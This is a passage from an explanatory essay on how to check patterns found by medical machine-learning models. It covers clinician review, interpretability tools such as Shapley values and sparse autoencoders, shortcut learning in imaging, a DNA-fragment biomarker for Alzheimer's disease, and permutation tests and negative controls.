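Researchers seldom ask clinicians to check a model's explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 169 studies of machine-learning models for chronic kidney disease. Only 16 used a method for explaining the model, and none of those 16 tested the explanations comprehensively with clinicians. Two other studies compared a model with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither explained the model.

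A clinician's approval would often have meant little anyway. In 122 of the 169 studies, the model only recognised kidney disease that patients already had, often from measurements such as creatinine, which doctors use to diagnose it. A kidney specialist would find it plausible that such a model relies on creatinine but learn nothing new from it.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked clinicians a question that researchers can check. They studied five programs that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. For each program, they trained image generators to alter a photograph until the program's classification changed, producing one version of the spot classed as benign and one classed as malignant. The training also discouraged changes that did not affect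 the classification.

Two blinded dermatologists then reviewed the pairs independently and in random order. For each pair, they first chose the version that looked more like a melanoma, then recorded every difference they saw in their own words, without a fixed list. They did not have to explain why a difference might matter. The study covered thousands of images.

Darker pigment in the spot was the most common difference for all five programs, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. But the dermatologists also recorded differences in the surrounding skin, such as its hair, its texture and how pink it was. A pinker background made the program DeepDerm more likely to class a spot as benign and Scanoma, a smartphone app, more likely to class it as malignant. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by shifting the colour of 20,260 images, and both programs' outputs changed in the direction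 the dermatologists' records had suggested. The colour probably reflects lighting or camera settings, so it is a shortcut. The researchers could not run this test on most other features because they had no reliable way to change one without changing others.

Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other programs detected melanoma more accurately. Agreement with experts was therefore a poor guide to which program predicted best.

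The design is limited because dermatologists can record only what they can see and describe, so it would not help much with a pattern like I87, which radiologists have not managed to characterise. It also shows what a program relies on rather than what melanoma looks like, so a feature that nobody had noticed before would still need testing in patients.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach by changing one feature at a time, across eight prediction tasks on photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. The review panel included social scientists and engineers as well as medical specialists. One model predicted low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, from photographs of the outer eye, and thicker eyeliner made it predict a lower level. The panel thought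 this was probably because women wear more eye makeup than men and tend to have less haemoglobin.

The panel's explanations are hypotheses too, and some are easy to check. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary with the same title, describe a model that predicted patients' race from chest X-rays and relied partly on the position of the collarbones, which differs between patients who stand for the X-ray and patients who lie in a hospital bed. In the researchers' data, the proportion of patients X-rayed in bed differed by race in the direction they expected. The corresponding check for the eyeliner would be whether it still predicts low haemoglobin among women alone.

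The panel also found possible new signs, such as a paler eyelid margin in people the model predicted would have high blood sugar. Earlier research had linked diabetes to disease of the eyelid glands, which makes this sign plausible. But that explanation came after the panel had seen the result, as any explanation for the Sagittarians' broken arms would have.

### Do experts' ratings predict results?

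Researchers could directly measure how well experts judge hypotheses by collecting ratings of many hypotheses and then testing all of them, including those rated poorly. Recent studies of AI-generated hypotheses have done only part of this.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, most of them in biology and medicine. Each scientist rated hypotheses that language models had generated from a question in the scientist's own recent paper. Scientists rated hypotheses closer to their own as more probable and less novel. When they decided which hypotheses they would pursue, their probability ratings counted about two and a half times as much as their novelty ratings.

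So an idea may seem plausible partly because it is familiar. That isn't necessarily a bias, since a scientist's own hypothesis may well be right, which would make similar ideas more likely to be right too. The ratings can't show whether it is a bias because nobody tested the hypotheses. The study suggests that language models from 2025 were poor substitutes for the reviewers. The models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, and the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' was never above 0.35.

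Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, collected both expert ratings and laboratory results but did not connect them, so their results can't show whether highly rated hypotheses do better in the laboratory. Co-Scientist is a system of AI agents, built by Google, that propose and criticise hypotheses. Experts ranked four AI systems on 11 research problems without knowing which system had produced which answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is the top rank and random ranking would give 2.5. The researchers describe these ratings as subjective and report laboratory tests of selected hypotheses separately.

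The closest thing to a direct comparison is a small experiment with the same system. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked for drugs against liver scarring in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Co-Scientist suggested three molecular targets, and one of the scientists chose two others after reading the literature. The team tested drugs against all five targets on small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets reduced scarring, while those against the scientist's two targets did not.

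Five targets are too few to say much about who chooses better. If the choices had been equally good, both successes would still have fallen among Co-Scientist's three targets 30% of the time. The scientist's two failures are more informative about whether plausible targets work. Drugs against one of them, EZH2, had already reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment, which is better support than most candidate findings have, but EZH2 still failed in the human tissue.

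### Running a useful review

Clinicians should rate each pattern before anyone knows how it performed in new patients, and the team should store the ratings where nobody can change them. The reviewers should not see p-values or know whether a model or a colleague proposed the pattern. They should also give their ratings before anyone asks them for a mechanism, because explaining a pattern can make people more likely to believe it, as in the study with the invented firefighters. At least two reviewers should rate each pattern independently. It helps if one of them knows how the data were recorded, such as a nurse or someone who assigns diagnosis codes.

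A single overall score for a pattern is hard to interpret because high plausibility can lower the score as well as raise it. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), some experts declined to recommend AI-generated hypotheses about persuasion because the hypotheses seemed too obvious. Reviewers should therefore rate plausibility and novelty separately.

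One useful test is to hide the direction of each pattern and ask clinicians to predict it. Someone guessing on 40 patterns would get 20 right on average, and 26 or more right about 4% of the time. If clinicians do no better than guessing, their explanations of the actual directions deserve little weight.

The team should also mix in false patterns without telling the reviewers which they are. Some can pair a real pattern with an outcome it does not predict. Others should be shortcuts that earlier work has exposed, like the eyeliner, because these are harder to recognise as false. The more false patterns clinicians call plausible, the less weight their approval deserves. In the earlier example, 32 real patterns, 128 confounded ones and about 2 flukes out of 1,000 candidates passed a replication, so 20% of those that passed were real. Suppose clinicians then call 80% of the real patterns plausible,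 but also 60% of the confounded ones and half of the flukes. Keeping only the plausible patterns would raise the share that are real from 20% to 25%, but would discard about 6 of the 32 real ones.

Reviewers can contribute more by proposing a test than by judging whether a pattern makes sense. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends looking for observations that would differ under competing explanations and checking whether researchers could obtain them safely and at reasonable cost. Clinicians are well placed to do this because they know which hospitals order a test for everybody and which patients never had the treatment. The team should then test some of the patterns reviewers rejected along with those they approved. Otherwise it won't know how many real findings the review discarded.

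## Looking inside the model to see what it used

Clinicians can judge a pattern only after someone has described it, and a neural network outputs a risk without a description of the patterns behind it. It computes that risk from a scan or a hospital record using millions of numbers, and no single one stands for smoking or a scarred liver. Researchers have several tools for working out what a prediction depends on. Each tests something narrower than its users often suppose, and none can show why a feature is associated with the disease.

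### Sharing the credit between two blood tests

When the data are facts such as age and blood pressure, researchers usually ask how much each fact raised or lowered one patient's predicted risk. A popular measure is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the 1950s how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the facts about the patient, and the winnings are the gap between the patient's predicted risk and the average. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a risk of 15% when the average is 10%. Age might contribute +2 percentage points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1. The contributions always add up to the gap, here 5 points.

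The formula for the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when i joins the group, and the fraction turns the sum into an average over every order in which the features could join. Two features can join in only two orders:

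φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

The earlier invented example of two blood tests, A and B, illustrates what happens when features are correlated. Of 1,000 patients, 480 have high results on both tests, 480 have low results on both, 20 have a high result only on A, and 20 have a high result only on B. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 20% when A is high and 5% when A is low, and does not use B. The average prediction is 12.5%, so the prediction for a patient with two high results is 7.5 percentage points above average.

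The share of B depends on what "only B is known" means. One option is to average the predictions for all patients with a high B. Of these 500 patients, 480 also have a high A, so v(B) is 19.4%, and the shares are:

φ_A = ½(20 − 12.5) + ½(20 − 19.4) = 4.05 points

φ_B = ½(19.4 − 12.5) + ½(20 − 20) = 3.45 points

Test B gets nearly half of the credit even though the model never uses it. The other option is to fill in the missing A at random from the whole population, even though this gives half of the patients a high B and a low A, a combination that only 20 of the 1,000 have. Then v(B) is 12.5%, A gets all 7.5 points and B gets none. This describes only this model accurately. A model that added 7.5 points for each high result would make the same predictions for the 960 patients whose tests agree, but each test would get 3.75 points.

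Neither version can show which test result causes the disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a variable with a high value may be a stand-in for something nobody measured. They also trained two kinds of model on 1,189 heart disease records, and both gave high importance to chest pain and to the slope of one part of the electrocardiogram. They take this agreement as a sign of consistency within the dataset. That is a fair reading, but the models would also agree if both relied on the same shortcut in those records.

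### Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders

For images, researchers often use a saliency map. A program calculates how much the prediction would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, explain why such a map rarely yields a hypothesis. The map for a program that recognises cats might highlight the whiskers, but it would not show whether longer whiskers make the animal more like a cat or more like a dog. Their own map for a network that estimates age from photographs highlighted almost the whole face.

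Some maps hardly depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's settings with random numbers, which erased what it had learned, and drew the maps again. Simple gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from some other popular methods barely did. Those methods mostly trace the edges in a picture, and their maps look convincing because edges outline the object.

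A probe tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular fact. Researchers record the network's internal values for each patient and train a small separate model to recover the fact from them. If the small model succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, Ludwig and Mullainathan cite work showing that photographs of the retina are enough to predict a patient's sex. A probe might therefore recover sex from a network trained to detect eye disease, even if the network did not use sex in its diagnoses.

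Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first listing the facts to look for, which is why Holland and colleagues used one in Glyph. Researchers usually combine it with attribution, an estimate of how much the prediction would change if one feature became more or less active. A readable feature is not necessarily something the network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models, whose weights were random. On automatic scores, the features were about as readable as those from trained models.

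An untrained network still passes on some of the structure of its input, so two texts that share a word produce similar activity. Two scans showing a lot of fluid in the abdomen (ascites) would probably do the same. A feature labelled "ascites" is therefore evidence about the scans, but may be little evidence of what the network learned in training. Repeating the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network would show what difference the training made. The problem is worse for claims about the network than for a candidate finding, because a feature that predicts illness in new patients does so whether it came from a trained or an untrained network.

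### A correct account of a shortcut

Even if a tool passes all these checks and correctly identifies what a model relies on, the model may be relying on a shortcut. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a network for detecting pneumonia used marks specific to each hospital's X-rays. Inspection can expose this kind of shortcut because the marks are clearly unrelated to the lungs.

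Inspection helps much less when a feature could come from either the disease or the care. In a sepsis model, the Shapley value for a lactate order might be large and correct. But the calculation uses only the model's inputs and predictions, so it would give the same number whether the order's link with sepsis came from the infection or from a doctor's suspicion. Inspection alone therefore cannot establish the third of the four claims, that a pattern comes from the disease.

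### Giving the pattern a name

Inspecting a model is more useful when people can describe what it relies on, because they can then look for it in patients without using the model. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a network by Pierson and colleagues that predicts patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians can. The X-rays seem to contain signs of damage that medicine does not yet understand, but the researchers could not isolate them.

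The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan propose a way to get from such a predictor to a testable hypothesis. Their example is the decision a US judge makes soon after an arrest about whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. They used arrests from one county in North Carolina, with 22,696 for training and 9,604 for reporting results. They left another 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted the article. The core findings were similar when they repeated the main analyses on those arrests.

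They began by training a network to predict the judge's decision from the police photograph alone. Its AUC was 0.625, against 0.780 for a model that also had the charge, the criminal record and other facts. Counting from 0.5, the face supplies 0.125 of the 0.280, or 45% of the predictive signal. (By R², the share is 27%.)

Next they asked whether the network had only rediscovered what psychologists already knew. Sex, age, skin tone, ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness, and guesses by paid participants together explained 22% of the variation in its predictions. Adjusting for all of these only slightly reduced the coefficient linking the network's prediction to the judge's decision, from 0.70 to 0.62.

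To find out what else the network used, the researchers needed pairs of faces that differed in that respect and in little else. Two real photographs differ in too many ways, and changing pixels directly to raise the prediction produces images that no longer look like faces. The researchers therefore trained a generative adversarial network, in which one program learns to draw realistic faces while another tries to tell them from real photographs. Starting from one artificial face, they changed it in small steps to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, using only faces that the first program could draw. In one pair, the predicted chances were 13% and 41%.

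The first test of the method was on age, where the answer was already known. Participants picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

For the jail predictions, 54 participants each looked at 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face had the higher predicted risk, and were told the answer after each guess. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Other participants, who saw real photographs and guessed the judges' decisions, were right only 51.4% of the time. When the 54 participants described the difference between the faces in their own words, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person was. The researchers relied on participants' descriptions because scientists who studied the pairs themselves might see patterns that aren't there, as people do in inkblots.

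Another 343 people then rated the real photographs for grooming, and the network did predict a lower chance of jail for better-groomed defendants. To look for other features, the researchers trained a new network on jailed and released defendants with matching grooming, so that grooming could no longer help it. A second group of participants looked at the new pairs, and about 22% of their comments described a fuller or heavier face.

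Up to this point the results concern the network. The researchers then compared the ratings with what judges had actually done, which no longer required the network at all:

| Comparison | Difference in the share jailed |
|---|---|
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 points |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 points |
| Violent and nonviolent charges | 4.8 points |

Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. People who work in the courts seemed unaware of this. When the researchers asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society why judges jail people, race was the only aspect of appearance that anyone mentioned.

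These are still associations. An unkempt defendant may differ from a tidy one in ways that a judge notices and a photograph does not capture. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the two features were not simply stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which participants played the judge and saw faces that the researchers had altered at random. Participants more often jailed defendants whose faces looked less well groomed or less heavy. Random alteration removes the confounding, but the decisions were hypothetical.

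The procedure has limits that would matter in medicine. The two new features and all the known ones together explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what it uses has no name. The generator can change only what it has learned to draw, and participants can name only things they have concepts for. The generator might be unable to draw I87, the liver pattern that radiologists could not characterise, and participants might be unable to name it. When participants can name a feature, the rest of the procedure is easy to apply in medicine. For example, Lang and colleagues' panel named a paler eyelid margin as a possible sign of high blood sugar, and nurses could rate eyelids in new patients and compare the ratings with blood tests. Researchers have altered electrocardiograms in a similar way, including in the 2026 work on sudden cardiac death.

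### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. Some of the DNA's letters carry a chemical tag, a methyl group, that helps control which genes are active. The pattern of tags differs between cell types. The company Prima Mente trained a foundation model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion units of DNA sequence and tags. The preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes using it to detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. In January 2026, Prima Mente and Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting neural networks, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, an analysis of how the model detects Alzheimer's.

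The classifier was trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the controls were similar to them in age and sex. Probes recovered each DNA fragment's length and methylation accurately from Pleiades' internal activity, and its place in the genome less accurately. A sparse autoencoder and attribution then identified nine features responsible for most of the classifier's performance, all strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the team, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to length.

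Fragment length reflects how cells wrap their DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes. Each spool holds about 147 letters, and the stretch that joins it to the next brings the total to about 167, a typical length for DNA fragments in the blood. When the researchers plotted Pleiades' internal activity for fragments of different lengths, the points formed a U-shaped curve, and they report that its curvature changes at these two lengths. This is hard to evaluate because they call the curvature at 167 a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. Goodfire also reports no comparison with an untrained copy of Pleiades. Such a comparison would be useful because almost any network that reads a fragment letter by letter is likely to carry some trace of the fragment's length.

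The team then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They ran a selection procedure on each of 100 random samples of the training patients and kept the 11 candidates that it chose at least 90 times. They combined these in a logistic regression.

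Success on the training patients would mean little after such a search. If all 2,478 measures were worthless and unrelated to one another, the best would still have an AUC of about 0.74 among 81 people. The real measures overlap, so the figure would be somewhat lower, but resampling the same patients would not expose the flukes. The evidence therefore rests on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA. They differed from the Oxford patients mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and perhaps in how laboratories had handled their blood:

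| Measures in the classifier | AUC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length runs from barely useful to nearly perfect performance, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, a classifier that guessed at random would score 0.78 or more only about 1% of the time.

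The evidence that length does better than methylation is weaker. The gap between the two AUCs is 0.23, and if their errors were independent, its interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.55. Both classifiers scored the same people, so their errors may be related, which could make the interval narrower. The evidence for the gain from 0.78 to 0.84 is weaker still. With 12 patients and 13 controls there are 156 patient-control pairs to rank, so a gain of 0.06 means that about nine more pairs were ranked correctly.

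### Disease or laboratory?

Batch effects are differences between groups of samples that arise from when, where or how laboratories processed them. To reduce them, the researchers replaced each person's measurements with ranks across the regions. Suppose one person's fragments average 160, 165 and 170 letters in three regions. Ranking removes the error from a machine that adds 5 to every length, because the order stays the same. But it doesn't remove errors that affect the regions unevenly. A chemical kit that loses short fragments only in the first region might raise that region's average to 172, which would move it from the lowest rank to the highest.

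An error of this second kind becomes a shortcut if it affects patients and controls differently. Suppose a delay before processing alters the ranks, and the delay affects 70% of patients' blood samples and 30% of controls'. A model could then reach an AUC of 0.70 by detecting only the delay. Such a model would pass the test in OPTIMA only if the same imbalance existed there. That is possible if, in both studies, patients gave blood at busy clinics and controls at scheduled research visits, though nobody has shown that this happened.

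Goodfire acknowledges in its limitations that fragment length may be predictive because it reflects the disease or because it is correlated with confounders, and that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism. The researchers also found that some of the 11 measures lie near genes with a known or plausible link to Alzheimer's. This adds little evidence, since people can find a plausible story for many kinds of pattern.

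They also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). They take this as a sign that the pattern is specific to Alzheimer's and not common to diseases that destroy brain cells. The result counts against some confounders, such as a general effect of being ill, which should also have separated the Parkinson's patients from the controls. But a classifier that had fitted the procedures used in the Alzheimer's studies would also fail on a Parkinson's dataset collected with different procedures. Processing blood samples from both diseases together in one laboratory would distinguish these explanations.

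### Larger studies

Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger groups was under way. On a second page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, it promised a publication on the experimental validation. The two companies do not seem to have published either by early December 2026.

Independent work supports a link between DNA fragments and Alzheimer's. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* analysed DNA fragments from 1,446 people and reports that the patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 older people with different genetic risks. This makes a complete fluke less likely, although the study did not test the 11 measures.

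The same study also makes confounding more plausible. Fragment sizes changed with age, and fragment patterns changed in vascular, neurologic and inflammatory diseases. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026) reported changes across many illnesses in 1,576 people, and its model predicted how long people would survive. Matching patients and controls by age and sex, as in the Oxford data, does not remove differences in heart disease or inflammation.

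Still, fragment patterns can be specific. Annapragada and colleagues' classifier for liver disease worked in a separate group of 221 people and gave few false alarms for other diseases. Both studies used a validation group of 231 people to predict outcomes, so they probably share patients and should not count as independent confirmations.

A new marker for Alzheimer's also has to add something to existing tests. According to National Geographic's *What Alzheimer’s Blood Tests Can’t Tell You About Your Dementia Risk* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared four blood tests for changes linked to the disease, including one for a protein called pTau217. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with a success rate of 89%, which rose to 97% in combination with proteins such as pTau217. Those figures show how much the proteins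 improve on Pleiades alone, but a doctor who can already order the protein test needs to know how much Pleiades would add to it. The January analysis doesn't answer that question for fragment length either, because it compared fragment length only with other measures of DNA.

Prima Mente may be able to find out. Pleiades is part of SANDBOX, a clinical study that GEN describes as running at 15 sites in the United Kingdom in patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Patients who turn out not to have Alzheimer's would be good controls, because the same clinics would take and ship their blood in the same way. With 200 people in each group, an AUC of 0.78 would have a confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.83. The laboratory should process the samples in random order, and the team should apply the 11 measures unchanged, alongside pTau217.

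## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Processing blood from patients and controls in random order would prevent one kind of false finding. Researchers can also measure how many false findings a method produces by applying it to questions whose answers they already know.

Rediscovery measures only how often a method reports real patterns. The odds that a finding is true also depend on how often the method reports false ones:

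odds that a reported pattern is real = odds before the search × (share of real patterns reported ÷ share of false patterns reported)

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends measuring the denominator of the fraction with a negative control, a test on a question whose true answer is "no effect". *DoAtlas-1* (2026) describes a clinical AI system whose developers measure the numerator with well-established relationships and the denominator with pairs of unrelated facts.

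### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained neural networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans, neither of which should be detectable from a knee. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

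The researchers ruled out chance as the explanation. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes such predictions to variables such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site. In a separate paper on the same data, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted with over 95% accuracy which clinical centre had taken an X-ray. That alone could be enough to explain the predictions about diet. If two centres contributed equal numbers of patients, and 63% of the patients at one ate refried beans but only 37% at the other, a network that could only tell the centres apart would predict who eats refried beans with an AUC of 0.63.

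Removing the effects of site and manufacturer helped only a little, because the networks then relied on other patterns. The researchers could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. As with a probe, being able to predict the year does not prove that a network relies on it in another task.

Beer is a weaker test than beans because men drink more of it, and an X-ray may well show a patient's sex. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports nearly perfect prediction of sex from chest X-rays. It also reports an AUC of 0.70 for predicting whether patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, probably because the images show age.

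The two AUCs are a useful baseline for these X-rays. A network that predicts a disease from the same X-rays with an AUC of 0.70 might contain no more information about that disease than the other networks contained about beer. But the baseline depends on how unevenly an outcome is spread across centres, years and kinds of patient, so a team needs several impossible targets that are spread about as unevenly as the disease.

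The year an X-ray was taken matters when a model predicts future illness, because it affects how long the patient is followed. A study that ends in 2024 has followed a patient X-rayed in 2012 for twelve years and one X-rayed in 2022 for two. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) points out that a model able to date the image can also infer how much follow-up was available. The model could then seem to predict illness partly by predicting the length of follow-up.

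### Shuffling the labels

Researchers can also use their own data to make a test with a known answer. In a permutation test, they shuffle the outcomes among the patients, retrain the model and score it again. The shuffled outcomes are unrelated to the patients' characteristics, so the AUC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays high, the high score comes from the procedure itself.

Wadduwage and colleagues designed a version for data in which thousands of measurements come from a few sources, such as images of bacteria from ten strains. If images of the same strain appear in both the training and the test data, a network can identify the strain and give it the label it had in training. It would do equally well if the labels were meaningless. The test works as follows:

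1. Train a network on the true labels, such as "resistant to antibiotics" and "not resistant", and record its accuracy on the test images, T.
2. Reassign the labels among the strains, so that all images of one strain still share a label.
3. Retrain the network on the new labels and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat for every possible reassignment. The p-value is the share of reassignments with an accuracy of T or higher.

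If five of ten strains are resistant, the resistance labels can be assigned in 252 ways, including the true one, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004.

The researchers first tried this on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other. A network told the groups apart with 98.5% accuracy, but the p-value was 0.91 because almost any other division of the ten digits worked just as well. When they rotated the first group by 10 degrees, the accuracy rose only to 99.7%, but the p-value fell to 0.008.

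They then tested networks on published data about bacteria. The first three tasks below use microscope images, and the last two use Raman spectra, which record how bacteria scatter laser light. For the spectra, the table gives the most accurate of three networks:

| Task | Accuracy | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant or not | 72.0% | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Gram-positive or Gram-negative (two types of cell wall) | 76.1% | 0.34 | 0.008 |
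| Two species | 77.0% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Treatable with penicillin or with meropenem | 80.1% | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| Staphylococcus resistant to methicillin or not | 80.2% | 0.80 | 0.1 |

The last two tasks have almost the same accuracy but very different p-values. For the staphylococci, 80% accuracy is no evidence of a sign of resistance, since eight of the ten possible labellings did at least as well. Wadduwage and colleagues conclude that the spectra lack such a sign. That is too strong, because five strains allowed only ten labellings, so no network could have reached a p-value below 0.1.

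The test can also miss a real signal. With a more powerful type of network, the p-value for the digits was still 0.34 at a 45-degree rotation. A deliberately weakened version of that network gave p-values that fell steadily as the rotation increased. The researchers think the first network was too strong for the task and so scored nearly as well on any labels.

Shuffling exposes overfitting and leakage between training and test data. It also exposes the effect of a long search, provided the team repeats the whole search after each shuffle. In the study of DNA fragments, for example, the team could shuffle the diagnoses of the 81 people in the training data, choose the best of the 2,478 measures again, and see what AUC chance alone produces.

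An association produced by a stable confounder would pass this test. In the invented patients with ascites, shuffling the cancer diagnoses breaks their link with cirrhosis as well as with ascites. The risk ratio would be close to 1 in nearly every shuffle, so the original ratio of 7.4 would look highly significant. The bean network would probably pass too, as would a sepsis model that relies on doctors' orders. Wadduwage and colleagues treat a low p-value as causal evidence, but if someone had photographed all the resistant strains on a Monday, a network could also get a low p-value by detecting that day's lighting.

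Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) offer a partial remedy in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*. They shuffle the outcomes only among patients who share the same value of the confounder. This breaks the direct link between the pattern and the outcome but keeps the link through the confounder. If researchers shuffled cancer diagnoses separately among patients with and without cirrhosis, the ratio for ascites would stay at about 7.4 on average, so the real result would no longer stand out.

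Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied this method to detecting Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of people walking. The people without the disease were usually younger. The AUC was above 0.81, but it was still about 0.7 after the disease labels were shuffled within groups of the same sex and similar age. They estimated that without this confounding the AUC would be about 0.66. When they used only patients and controls matched by age and sex, the shuffled AUC fell to 0.5, as expected without confounding. The method works only for confounders that have been recorded in enough detail. Dividing age into just two bands hid much of the confounding.

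### Questions whose answer should be no

Negative controls can reveal confounders that nobody recorded. Researchers keep the same data and method but replace either the outcome or the exposure with one that should show no effect. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives two examples of negative-control outcomes. One study of influenza vaccination used hospital admissions for injury, which the vaccine should not prevent. Another compared two blood thinners by how often patients had ingrown nails. If vaccinated people have fewer injuries, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with, and researchers would wrongly credit the vaccine with some of the difference in their other illnesses.

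A search such as Glyph could generate its own controls. Holland and colleagues report that some of its features mark tubes, drains and traces of surgery, which could confound predictions. A drain can't cause dementia, so an association between the two would measure how far general ill health or hospital practices can raise an odds ratio above 1. Drains would be a bad control for sepsis, since they can let in bacteria. Researchers could also test all 4,285 features against impossible outcomes. In the real search, 0.74% of the pairs passed the threshold. If 0.5% of the impossible pairs also passed, about two-thirds of the 4,463 associations might be due to bias.

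Another test is to exchange records between patients. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives each patient another patient's sequence of events, so that no real effect is possible. It does this eight times and subtracts the average result from the estimate for the real records. If the real estimate is 0.30 and the exchanged records give an average of 0.12, 0.18 is left to explain.

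The most systematic use of negative controls comes from research on the side effects of drugs. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) repeated, as closely as they could, a published study linking isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, to liver injury and another linking sertraline, an antidepressant, to bleeding in the upper gut. They then applied the same methods to negative controls, drugs that do not cause the outcome as far as anyone knows. A drug qualified only if its official label did not list the outcome or anything related to it, a reference book on drug-induced diseases did not list the drug as a cause, and no published study showed that it was one.

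At a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of the harmless drugs should have looked significant. Far more did:

| Study | Harmless drugs | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid users and other tuberculosis patients | 34 | 17 | 2 |
| Sertraline use in people with and without bleeding | 46 | 33 | 5 |
| The same people on and off sertraline | 46 | 33 | 3 |

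Before correction, the isoniazid result and both sertraline results had p-values below 0.001. After correction, the p-value for isoniazid was 0.01, and the p-values for sertraline were 0.71 in one design and 0.84 in the other.

### From controls to a corrected p-value

The correction, called empirical calibration, replaces the assumption that a method has no bias with an estimate of its bias. Let yᵢ be the logarithm of the odds ratio for control i, and sᵢ its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance. Logarithms are convenient because "no effect" becomes 0. Schuemie and colleagues assume that each control has its own bias, and that these biases follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. They choose the μ and τ that make the observed results for the controls most likely. For a new result y with standard error s, the corrected test statistic is

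z = (y − μ) / √(τ² + s²)

The ordinary statistic is y/s, which is the same formula with μ and τ set to 0.

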